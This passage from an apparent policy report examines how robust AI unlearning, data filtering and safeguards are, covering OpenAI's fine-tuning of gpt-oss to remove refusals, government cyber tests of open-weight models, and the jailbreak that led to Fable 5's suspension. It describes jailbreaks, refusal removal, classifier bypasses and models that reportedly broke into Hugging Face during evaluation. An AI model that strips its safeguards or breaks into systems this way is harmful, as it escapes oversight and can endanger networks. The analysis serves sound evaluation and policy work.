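Researchers have made unlearning harder to reverse, but so far the improvements mostly delay relearning. Sondej, Yang and colleagues ran hundreds of small experiments for *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN* (2025) and found that relearning usually undid unlearning immediately. Their method trains a copy of the model to relearn the material, uses the copy to find what to weaken in the original, and blocks changes that would harm ordinary performance. It did 40 percent better than TAR in tests on models with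 at most about a billion weights.

The researchers targeted a skill, writing Python code, as well as facts. But they retrained the models on more of the same material, so some of the recovered skill may have been new learning.

An unlearning method can look successful until someone fine-tunes the model. In *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning*, Tang and Khanna (2026) tested a model treated with SimNPO, a common unlearning method, and found that 32 steps of fine-tuning closed more than half of the gap between it and the same model before unlearning. They argue that such methods suppress forgotten material in the output but leave it in the model's internal activity.

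Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, offer an explanation for the speed of recovery. A model's internal activity varies a lot in a few directions, which many different texts share, and only slightly in the many others. Ordinary unlearning mostly changes the shared directions, and retraining quickly pushes them back. For any one direction, they estimate the share of the change that retraining reverses as:

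recovery ≈ 1 − exp(−*c* × *σ*² × *T*)

Here *σ*² is how much the activity varies in that direction, *T* is the number of retraining steps, and *c* is a constant. If *c* is 0.1, ten steps reverse about 63 percent of the unlearning in a direction where *σ*² is 1. Where *σ*² is 0.01, ten steps reverse only 1 percent, and reversing 63 percent takes 1,000 steps. The formula implies that recovery is slower in the less-used directions but still possible, although Xiao and colleagues argue separately that retraining cannot reliably rebuild what was there.

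They designed a method that concentrates on those less-used directions and tested it as Deeb and Roger had, by retraining the model on some facts and asking it about others. The original model answered 57.6 percent of the cybersecurity questions correctly. RMU reduced that to 28.7 percent, but retraining raised it to 54.6. The new method, combined with two existing techniques, scored 25.9 percent after unlearning and only 31.6 after retraining, with almost no loss of general knowledge.

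This is the best evidence here that unlearning can come close to removing knowledge from a model while leaving it usable. But the evidence comes from testing one kind of retraining on a model with 8 billion weights, and an attacker could train for longer or in a different way.

A newer method, described in *Where, What, and How to Forget* (Das and Roy, November 2026), lowered the average WMDP score of Qwen3-8B from 62.1 to 38.9 percent while preserving 95.8 percent of its general performance. That is still well above chance, which could reflect remaining knowledge or tricks such as choosing the longest answer. When Das and Roy retrained the model on the hazardous subject, its score rose substantially, though more slowly than with other methods. They describe recovery as "delayed rather than prevented".

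Delaying recovery of the knowledge has some value, because an amateur may give up if it takes days of work and expert help. A rule based on a stated amount of elicitation effort could give the developer credit for that delay, unlike a rule that required the capability to be absent.

### Untraining and unlearning

Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, argue that researchers have used "unlearning" to mean two different things. Untraining reverses the effect of particular documents on a model. Unlearning, in their narrower sense, removes the whole subject or behavior that those documents represent. A developer that claims to have removed virology from a model could mean either.

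Let *D* be all the training data, *S* the documents that the developer tells the algorithm to forget, and *B* all the documents in *D* about the subject. The two goals are then:

untraining: the result should match a model trained on *D* without *S*

unlearning: the result should match a model trained on *D* without *B*

Suppose the training data contains 1,000 papers about a family of viruses and the developer selects 100 of them for removal. Perfect untraining would produce a model equivalent to one trained on the other 900, which would still contain a lot of information about those viruses. It might answer questions about the 100 deleted papers correctly, because the others cover similar material. Removing the papers' influence would remove knowledge of the viruses from the model only if the developer found all 1,000.

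Untraining suits privacy law. Someone who exercises the "right to be forgotten" wants a company to remove their own records, not everything the model has learned about people in general. Untraining might also be an adequate remedy when a company is accused of using stolen laboratory data. But a company could truthfully say "we removed these papers from the model" even if the model can still help someone make a weapon.

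A regulator concerned with weapons would need a claim of unlearning, which is much harder to verify. Triantafillou and colleagues acknowledge that developers may be unable to identify every example of a behavior in their data. A few examples also do not define the subject precisely. One hundred papers on a virus could represent that virus, virology or biology. A developer that chose the narrowest reading could claim success while leaving most of the dangerous knowledge in place. A legal claim of removal would therefore have to define the subject separately from the examples used to remove it.

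Even perfect unlearning would not guarantee that a model lacked the hazardous ability. Unlearning is judged against a model that never saw the subject, and such a model might still work out some of it from related material. Developers can train such a model by filtering the training data, so experiments on filtering show how much protection successful unlearning could offer.

### Leaving the knowledge out

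O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. To build their filter, they had a language model extract key terms from 24,453 biology papers. The filter flagged any document that contained at least two of the terms, which was about 8 percent of the main dataset. The stricter version discarded every flagged document. A milder version used a classifier to keep harmless flagged documents in the last phase of training, which roughly halved the number discarded in that phase. Filtering took less than 1 percent of the compute used for training, and the researchers saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

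The filtered models did no better than chance on the version of the biology test that scores each answer separately. Circuit-breaking lowered multiple-choice scores slightly more than filtering did when the models were not retrained, but filtering was far more durable under retraining. The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of biology papers, more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards had withstood. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text did not affect their hazardous knowledge.

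Each run of that attack took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, which costs roughly $70 at the $2 an hour assumed earlier for renting a chip. It used less than a thousandth as much text as the original training. The experiment shows that filtering can defeat a cheap attempt to restore knowledge, but not how the models would fare against someone with $50,000 and better documents. Retraining a larger model would cost more, but a larger model might also learn faster.

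Filtering gives no protection when the prompt supplies the missing information. The researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the summaries of biology papers. The questions were meant to be hard for a non-expert to answer unaided but trivial with the summary. The filtered models did well when the summary was in the prompt. Adding circuit-breaking made them fail even with the summary, but no combination of safeguards withstood fine-tuning combined with a summary in the prompt.

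O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the right paper with a search tool could simply read it, so the model may add little. That argument is good for single facts but less convincing for a model that could combine dozens of papers into a plan, which these small models were not built to do. For a closed model, the weakness can be useful, because a company could give only vetted researchers access to a database of sensitive papers.

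The researchers also tried replacing the missing knowledge with false information by adding altered biology papers to the last phase of training. This gave no clear benefit over filtering alone, and fine-tuning on the altered papers often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect that the papers made the models more familiar with biology vocabulary and so better at guessing.

O'Brien and colleagues tested their filter only on biology. Filtering may be much less effective against hacking, which depends heavily on general programming ability. A model that never reads about a virus has few other ways to learn its properties, but a model that is very good at finding ordinary mistakes in software can also find the ones that attackers exploit. A developer could remove that ability only by making the model worse at the work most customers want from it. So a rule that gave developers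 credit for filtering would still have to require tests of what the filtered model can do.

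## Tests of released models with safeguards removed

Evaluators of commercial models have to get past refusals to measure what the models can do, so they ask developers for versions with fewer safeguards. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body within the Commerce Department, said in May 2026 that developers frequently give it models with reduced or removed safeguards. It gets these models through agreements with the companies. It had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, including some of unreleased models.

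A developer can remove safeguards for a test by switching off the classifiers around a model but leaving its trained refusals in place, or by supplying a helpful-only version that has neither. Testers need to report which they used, because a model without classifiers may still decline some of the tasks. Such testing is also risky. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models that broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, in 2026 were running in internal evaluations with reduced safeguards.

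### OpenAI's attack on its own open model

In August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. Its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) acknowledges that attackers could fine-tune the models for harm and that the company could not then revoke access. Studies since 2023 had already shown that refusal training can be undone for little money. Before the release, OpenAI's researchers therefore tried to make the larger model as dangerous as they could in biology and hacking.

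*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) assumed an attacker who has machine-learning expertise, good tools for reinforcement learning and a computing budget of millions of dollars, and who can collect specialist data but cannot build a comparable model from scratch.

They first rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model did about as well as before on a general science test. For biology, they then trained it to search the web while reasoning and to answer specialist questions, including those in WMDP. They also had OpenAI's o3 insert errors into laboratory protocols for gpt-oss to find. This training taught the model new things as well as drawing out what it already knew, which was appropriate because the purpose was to find out how capable a model an attacker could end up with.

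The researchers compared the result with a helpful-only version of o3 and with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. They used jailbreaks and repeated attempts to get past the open-weight models' refusals, and did not fine-tune those models.

| Biology test | Expert score | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against the other open models |
|---|---|---|---|
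| Written answers on the stages of making a biological threat | About 20% | Worse | No clear difference |
| Multiple-choice questions on practical know-how | 80% | One point better | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published protocols (ProtocolQA) | 54% | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Troubleshooting 52 protocols that are not online | Set by 12 biologists with PhDs | Worse | Clearly better |

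The released gpt-oss scored zero on the first of these tests because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version beat the experts' score. An evaluator who tested only the released model would not have discovered this ability. Most of the gains in biology came from removing refusals and from the web browser. The fine-tuned model remained worse than the experts at finding errors in protocols, even after training aimed at that weakness. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, helped run four more tests, on which the fine-tuned model averaged about the same as o3.

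OpenAI had also filtered the pre-training data and cut several biology datasets by about half. This had no visible effect on the model's biology scores, which were close to those of o4-mini, a model of similar general ability trained without the cut. O'Brien and colleagues got a much stronger effect by discarding every document their filter flagged. A developer's statement that it "filtered biology data" could describe either approach, so it is weak evidence without test results.

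The hacking results were different. The researchers trained gpt-oss on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles solved by breaking into a program to find hidden text. Its score on professional-level challenges rose slightly, within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. In five simulated networks, every model failed unless it received hints. The original gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, so there was no refusal to remove. It failed mostly because of general weaknesses, such as managing its time badly or abandoning a promising approach. The researchers estimated that it would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75 percent of the professional set.

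Wallace and colleagues write that two findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss. First, the fine-tuned gpt-oss was generally no better than o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below the "High" level of its Preparedness Framework. In biology, "High" means giving novices meaningful help to create known threats. The company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach that level either. Second, other open models scored close to gpt-oss on most of the biology tests, so publishing it would add little to what attackers already had.

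### Objections to the budget and the baselines

Training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips, which would cost about $4.2 million at the $2 an hour assumed earlier. The attacker's assumed high seven-figure budget would cover that whole run, though not the staff, data and failed experiments behind it. This attacker mainly lacks expertise, and the study does not consider a state with both money and expertise.

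One reasonable reply is that such a state has less need of gpt-oss, because it could train its own model or start from someone else's. But this does not cover an example from METR (2025), which reviewed the study's methods. A biology start-up might heavily retrain the model for legitimate research and then publish the new weights. Others could then misuse those weights without the start-up's money or skill. METR notes that OpenAI's threat model excluded this case.

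The researchers may also have achieved less than their assumed attacker could. They acknowledge that their training data was fairly small, that their supporting software was simple, and that putting the filtered documents back into pre-training might have improved the model further. However, they used OpenAI's own reinforcement learning methods, which few attackers could match, and several extra techniques they tried for hacking added no more than four percentage points.

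Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the other open models, so they underestimated what those models could do. This makes their choice of comparison models easier to defend, because the error made gpt-oss look like a bigger advance than it was and so counted against release. But a comparison with rivals cannot show that a model is safe in absolute terms. A series of open models, each only slightly more capable than the last, could all pass this test and still end up dangerous. Wallace and colleagues give the same warning and recommend considering absolute as well as marginal risk.

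The comparison with o3 is easier to challenge, because it depends on OpenAI's earlier judgment that o3 was below "High". According to METR, o3 was close to that level and had beaten the expert score on three of four biology tests. The exception was ProtocolQA, which tests finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, so a large part of the case rested on that one test. METR asked for clear criteria for "High". OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds in advance for biology and chemistry, but did not share them or its reasons for them.

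METR's review improved the study. METR made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI reported adopting nine, including more training on material like ProtocolQA. METR considered that OpenAI had met five of its six most urgent requests and only partly addressed the sixth, which concerned the criteria. But OpenAI limited the review to suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days, METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the published account.

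### Government tests of open models in 2026

Governments tested several stronger open-weight models in 2026, but without the fine-tuning that OpenAI had used. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covers a Chinese model that was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out in June. CAISI ran the weights on its own servers, so it had the access needed to retrain the model, but it did not test any version with the trained refusals removed.

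In ExploitBench, one of CAISI's tests, models try to turn known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 percent and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 57.2 percent. In these capability tests, the US models ran without their outside safeguards but kept their trained refusals. GLM-5.2 refused most of a set of openly malicious hacking requests, even when CAISI added public jailbreaks. It refused none of ten ExploitBench tasks, which had no openly malicious wording, so its refusals probably did little to lower its hacking score.

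CAISI's biology test measured how often GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were correct. GLM-5.2 answered more of the questions than the US models did. This is some evidence of how readily the model helps, but almost none of how much hazardous knowledge it has. CAISI describes its safeguard results as a lower bound because people can modify downloaded weights to remove refusals.

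The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also tested GLM-5.2, along with DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts them four to seven months behind the leading closed models, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. DeepSeek's model sometimes refused, but AISI got past this by asking again. AISI did no special elicitation and thinks its results slightly underestimate the models. If a company suppresses a hacking ability in its closed model, defenders may have only a few months before an open model has the same ability with safeguards that anyone can remove.

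The gap may be shorter for some abilities. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, UK AISI's simulated 32-step attack on a small company network. In July, UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on the same network. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* reports that Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts. On average it reached step 17, while the best US models reached step 28.5. The average may understate the threat from Kimi K3, because an attacker can try again.

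| Test | Open-weight model | Were trained refusals removed? | Was the model fine-tuned for the dangerous task? | Dangerous abilities measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wallace and colleagues, 2025 | gpt-oss-120b | Yes | Yes | Biology and hacking |
| CAISI, 2026 | GLM-5.2 | No | No | Hacking |
| AISI, 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | No, but testers repeated refused tasks | No | Hacking |
| UK AISI and CAISI, 2026 | Kimi K3 | None reported | None reported | Hacking |

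For hacking, the lack of fine-tuning may not have changed the results much. These models seldom refused, and OpenAI had gained little by training gpt-oss on hacking challenges. But gpt-oss is only one model, and it had already been through extensive reinforcement learning. For biology, the lack of fine-tuning would be a serious omission. On one test where gpt-oss could outscore experts, it scored zero only because it refused to answer. A government that tested an open model's biological knowledge by prompting it could mistake such refusals for a lack of knowledge.

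### Zero Energy and the "Critical" rating

AISI disabled the cyber safeguards on two closed OpenAI models and tested them on its hardest simulated company network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 1, 2026) reported that both models broke into the network in every completed run, without human help. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

Zero Energy simulates the network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. In earlier simulations, AISI had planted a weak route for models to find. This time it planted none, and experts reviewed the network's security design. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, at a median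 of 42.6 hours and $429. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, behavior AISI had not seen before in its simulated networks.

OpenAI had already given GPT-6 Astra its highest cyber rating. On September 1, after further tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that the model was "Critical". A model earns this rating if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find previously unknown flaws of all levels of severity in many well-protected, real-world critical systems, and develop working attacks on them, without human intervention.
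- It can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, from beginning to end, when given only a general goal.

OpenAI's evidence mostly concerned finding and exploiting software flaws. Working with experts, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the host computer. It also took full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account. These tests did not use the default public configuration, so the rating describes what the model can do with more permissive access.

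AISI's result bears mainly on the second condition, and the institute considers that it supports the rating. However, Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that a setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended. They had no login credentials, but in effect they started like an attacker who already had a foothold. The test is therefore better evidence that the models can take over a network from inside than that they can get into one. OpenAI's browser attack provides some of the missing evidence about getting in. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately.

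No security team was watching the network either, so the test could not show whether the models would escape detection. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation, suggests that stealth has improved less than other skills. GPT-6 Astra scored 52 percent on evasion tasks, compared with 51 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular also saw no successful attacks by GPT-6 Astra on fully hardened targets, whereas the models AISI tested compromised its network every time. These results don't contradict each other, because the evaluators used different targets and AISI's models had the accidental head start. But they show that treating Irregular's failed attacks as a limit on the model would have been risky. AISI treats even its own successes as "a floor, not a ceiling" for what the models can do.

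Under OpenAI's framework, the "Critical" rating requires stronger protection during development as well as before release. A model that can attack networks could do so from inside the company, where even a good filter on the public product would not stop it. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened protections against misuse and against unauthorized actions by the model.

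### What the result leaves out about the public product

AISI states that its results do not reflect the models' performance with safeguards on. The public GPT-6.2 Astra has trained refusals, classifiers and monitoring, and OpenAI limits more permissive access to approved security users. Thesis9 reports that AISI tested a pre-launch version, and that OpenAI told *The Guardian* it had then released the model with tighter safeguards.

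The one relevant figure OpenAI has published comes from its own set of cyber jailbreak tests, in which GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker's chance of success could be lower than the remaining 8.5 percent, because an attack on a network takes many steps, the classifiers might stop a request that the model accepts, and OpenAI can act against an account. It could also be higher, because a determined attacker could invent jailbreaks that OpenAI's set does not include, or split the work into requests that look like ordinary security testing. Neither the refusal rate nor the AISI result shows how far such an attacker would get.

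A more informative test would run the same task twice, with safeguards off and then on. CAISI did something close to this on ExploitBench. It measured the US models' abilities with their external safeguards disabled, then gave the public configurations ten of the tasks and counted the messages before a refusal or block. On Zero Energy, the run with safeguards on would need skilled people trying to get the model to finish the attack. The difference between the two runs would estimate how much the safeguards protect against attackers of that skill.

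### Choosing a test that fits the release

A regulator needs both the unguarded and guarded scores for a hosted model. The unguarded score measures what a thief or an insider could get, and therefore what the developer has to protect, while the guarded score measures what a customer could get. Two companies could have models with equal unguarded scores but very different products, as the classifiers on Claude Fable 5 suggest. If customers can fine-tune the hosted model, testers should also attack the fine-tuning service, within the limits the developer sets on it.

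Tests through a chat window are much less useful for an open-weight model. The main test should therefore be fine-tuning by people at least as capable as the likely attackers. They should first train the model to stop refusing, then train it to do better at the dangerous task, because removing refusals can leave other kinds of suppression in place.

Timing also matters more for open models, because nobody can recall published weights after a bad result. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 as a hosted product on July 16 and planned to publish the weights by July 27. AISI and CAISI released their findings on July 23, four days before that deadline. They had run only a selection of their cyber tests because of how the model was hosted.

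## A case from 2026: the suspension of Claude Fable 5

Nobody can recall an open-weight model, but a government can order a company to restrict a hosted one, as the United States did in June 2026. Three days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using it, and Anthropic switched it off for everyone. Researchers had found a way past some of its safeguards, and the government and the company disagreed about how much of the model's suppressed hacking ability this had unlocked.

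### One model, several products

On June 9 Anthropic released Mythos 5 to vetted members of Project Glasswing, its program for organizations that defend important software, and Fable 5 to the public. Fable 5's classifiers passed requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, along with suspected attempts by rivals to distill the model. Anthropic also said in its launch announcement that it planned a version for selected biology researchers, with the biology and chemistry safeguards off and the cyber safeguards on. One set of weights would then support three products with different visible abilities.

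The cyber safeguard used a probe to monitor the model's internal activity in every exchange. The probe passed suspicious exchanges to a separate language model, which helped decide whether to block them. Probes are too unreliable to prove in court what knowledge a model contains, but screening can tolerate more errors because a second system checks the flagged exchanges and a false alarm usually means only that the user gets a weaker answer.

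With the safeguards off, Mythos 5 was far better than Opus 4.8 at some kinds of hacking and only slightly better at others, according to the results Anthropic published at launch.

| Test, with safeguards off | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a working attack from known Firefox crashes | 88.4% | 8.8% |
| Milestones reached in attacking Chrome's JavaScript engine (ExploitBench) | 78% | 40% |
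| Finding a memory error in fully patched open-source software, without hints | 80.0% | 61.5% |
| Reproducing a known flaw from a short description (CyberGym) | 83.8% | 78.1% |

Fable 5 passed nearly all such work to Opus 4.8, so the difference between the columns is roughly the ability that the safeguards held back. The difference was very large for turning a flaw into an attack and small for reproducing a flaw already described. A bypass that releases the first skill is therefore more serious than one that releases only the second.

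Anthropic reported that the classifiers triggered in fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average. On ExploitBench they flagged 407 of 410 runs, though only after an average of 27 turns. The company concluded that Fable 5 gave no more help with hacking than Opus 4.8 did. But nobody in those runs tried to evade the safeguards, so the conclusion holds only for users who don't get past them.

Anthropic also had people attack the safeguards before launch. Its announcement mentioned more than 1,000 hours of outside testing without a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks most or all hacking tasks. Details in the system card make this result less impressive. Most of the attempts targeted Opus 4.8 fitted with similar safeguards, and participants could not automate their attacks through the programming interface or rewind a conversation after a block. They found two jailbreaks that each worked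 on a single simple task. A smaller private contest on Fable 5 itself drew 2,000 submissions, and none succeeded.

Anthropic's automated attacker, which could start again after a block, completed 5 percent of a set of short hacking tasks with Fable 5, compared with 57 percent with Opus 4.8. The UK's AI Security Institute got further by combining manual and automated methods. Within a few hours, its testers had a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about hacking. After about two more days, they could sometimes get several steps of a malicious task from it. They had not yet extracted a complete long attack when the model went on sale, and they were still working at that point.

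Anthropic expected its safeguards to withstand "several days of continuous attack by top red team experts", but warned that someone would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually. It planned to make attacks slow and expensive, then detect them through monitoring, so it began keeping business customers' data for 30 days.

### From the directive to the return

The trouble began with a report from Amazon, whose researchers found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and used it to make the model identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The government learned of the report.

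According to the Miami Herald's *The White House asks Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 days after release*, Anthropic received a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12. Citing national security authorities, Lutnick told the company to cut off all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the directive as the first known American use of export controls of this kind. The government did not rely on Executive Order 14409, which sets up only a voluntary review.

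On June 26 the government allowed a set of American organizations to use Mythos 5 again. The Commerce Department ended the controls on June 30, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on July 1.

The less protected version therefore came back first. This makes sense if the government was concerned about who could reach the underlying ability, because it could approve a list of organizations but not the whole public. The directive had also covered both products, although the bypass involved only Fable 5's safeguards, and it had not covered Opus 4.8. In practice, it applied to one set of weights, regardless of their safeguards.

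### What each side argued

The government's reasons are known mainly from officials' remarks to reporters. According to a Politico report summarized by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had a series of tense calls with officials including Lutnick, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross. The officials reportedly felt they had "proof" that Amazon's findings were serious enough to raise national security concerns. An unnamed senior White House official called export controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us." David Sacks, the administration's former AI adviser, supported the decision.

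The government had a stronger technical argument, though no official is on record as making it. The bypass was evidence that the safeguards could fail, and the ability they suppressed was exceptional. British testers had already progressed from single answers to several steps of an attack in about two days. Officials who saw a first bypass on the third day after launch could not be sure that a second, broader one would take much longer, and a short suspension would give them time to find out.

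Anthropic published its first reply, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the same day. The company said that the letter gave no specific details of the concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. It said the vulnerabilities in the demonstration it had reviewed were minor, previously known and within reach of other public models. It objected that a narrow jailbreak should not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and that the same standard would stop nearly every new release in the industry. But it accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law.

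By June 30 Anthropic had more detailed evidence. It reported that less capable models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried, including Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic believed the bypass had reached only the "safety margin", the probably harmless requests that the classifiers block to make sure they catch similar harmful ones.

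Anthropic and the government agreed that a bypass existed. Anthropic is the only source for the comparison with weaker models and for the report that CAISI, the government's testing center, considered both the old and new safeguards "extraordinarily strong". The claim that officials had begged for cooperation comes from one anonymous official. Neither Anthropic nor the government is a neutral source on whether the suspension was necessary.

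Anthropic's comparison works like the control model in an elicitation experiment. If Haiku 4.5 can write the same code, then Fable 5's output is not evidence that the method unlocked a Mythos-level ability. This is plausible, since Opus 4.8 scores nearly as high as Mythos 5 on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce flaws somebody has described. But the comparison covers only what Amazon's researchers obtained, and the government also had reason to worry about what someone else could obtain with the same method. Failing to extract more would give only a lower bound on what the method can extract.

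Testers could have run a better test by using the bypass on the Firefox tasks, where the underlying model succeeded 88.4 percent of the time and Opus 4.8 succeeded 8.8 percent of the time. A score near 9 percent would have supported Anthropic's position, while a score near 88 percent would have shown that the safeguard had failed where it mattered most. Anthropic's post does not report such a test, though the company may have run one during its two weeks of work with the government.

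Anthropic trained a new classifier anyway. It says the classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases, and that in the remaining cases the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. The classifier also causes more false alarms during ordinary programming. The company promised the government earlier access to powerful new models and their safeguards, quick notice of significant jailbreaks, and computing power for joint research.

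### A scale for jailbreaks

Part of the difficulty in June was the lack of an agreed way to rate the severity of a jailbreak. Anthropic began drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, and published an early version at the start of July. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes the scale as a way for companies and governments to discuss the risk. It runs from CJS-0, for informational findings, to CJS-4, for critical ones. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

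Evaluators score a jailbreak on four axes and add the results. If the first score, for capability gain, is zero, they stop and record CJS-0. The total sets a minimum level, which they can raise but not lower. They might raise it if, for instance, the jailbreak revealed a new critical flaw in widely used software or the developer had no quick way to fix it.

| Axis | Low score | High score | The bypass Amazon reported |
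|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models do as well | The output matches or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences | Zero if Anthropic's comparison is right |
| Breadth | Works on a single vulnerability | Works on many targets or kinds of attack | Probably above zero, because it exposed several vulnerabilities |
| Ease of weaponization | Needs skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try | Unclear from public accounts |
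| Discoverability | Takes months of specialist work and stays confidential | Already public | Uncertain, though researchers found it within days of launch |

On Anthropic's evidence, the bypass is a CJS-0, and the last three rows don't count. If the method could also have found flaws that other models miss, the first score would rise and the other rows would count. The scale would have helped by narrowing the June dispute to whether the method could find such flaws, but it would not have settled the dispute, because someone other than Anthropic would still have needed to answer that question. Anthropic wrote the draft just after a dispute over its own product, so an outside body should test whether the scoring rules favor developers.

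The first axis measures marginal uplift against a baseline that changes over time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell just before then would have been serious. Today the same jailbreak, producing the same model behavior, would score zero because every scanner detects the flaw.

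A moving baseline makes sense for deciding how urgently to repair a safeguard, since an attacker with an equally good free tool has little reason to use a jailbreak. It is less suitable for judging how dangerous a model is. Anthropic's own threshold for new biological weapons suggests a fixed baseline, and California's SB 53 does not extend its exception for publicly available information to information available only from other AI models. A developer could therefore truthfully report a zero on the jailbreak scale for output that the California exception would not cover.

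On November 10, Ferreira (2026) reported in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* that the Frontier Model Forum had also proposed a rating system, modeled on CVSS, the standard scoring system for software flaws. It grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, criteria similar to those in Anthropic's draft. The system remains a proposal, and a government would still have to decide which rating justifies which response.

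A shared scale would also leave the developer in charge of fixes. Gleave complains in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that developers dispute the severity of what outside testers report, set their own timetables for fixes and never guarantee that they will act. Gleave leads FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for several developers, and so has unusually good access. Independent rating would help with disputes over severity, but the timetable would need a separate rule.

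FAR.AI has also tried measuring safeguards by the cost of breaking them. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Fable 5's safeguards held in July, while those of two competitors' models were broken for less than $300 each. A price is easier to put into a regulation than a judgment that safeguards are "strong", because it directly estimates the effort an attacker needs to elicit a suppressed capability.

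### Blocked or missing?

Fable 5 was also hard to measure because, at launch, its safeguard against requests to help build rival frontier models was hidden, unlike its other safeguards. Fortune (2026) reported that the original system card described this intervention as "not visible to the user" and as limiting the model's effectiveness, so Fable 5 would still answer, but less well. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic.

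The share was tiny, but the secrecy cast doubt on many more answers. Suppose a researcher asked Fable 5 to design a system for training a large model and got a mediocre plan. The researcher could not tell whether the model lacked the skill or the safeguard had weakened the answer. Evaluators face the same difficulty with password-locked models, which make ordinary mistakes instead of refusing. Anthropic had described the safeguard in its system card, but users could not see when it applied.

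After a public outcry, Anthropic dropped the hidden version within two days of launch. Flagged requests about frontier AI development would now go visibly to Opus 4.8, as those about cybersecurity and biology already did, and the programming interface would return a reason. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, quoted the company's apology for making "the wrong tradeoff" and welcomed the change, but wanted the whole category of refusals removed. Anthropic revised the system card on June 11 to match. One drawback of visible notices is that attackers can use them to learn which wording set off the classifier.

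Because the blocks were visible, testers knew that something was missing from their results, but not what it was. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, several independent organizations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their questions or passed them to Opus 4.8, a weaker model. On ProgramBench, a programming test, every task went to Opus 4.8. Some evaluators also withheld their private questions because of the new data retention policy.

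An invented example shows how much a tester can still work out. Suppose a test has 100 tasks and the classifiers flag 30. Fable 5 solves 56 of the other 70, and Opus 4.8 solves 12 of the flagged ones. The product's score is 68, but the underlying model's score could be anything from 56 to 86:

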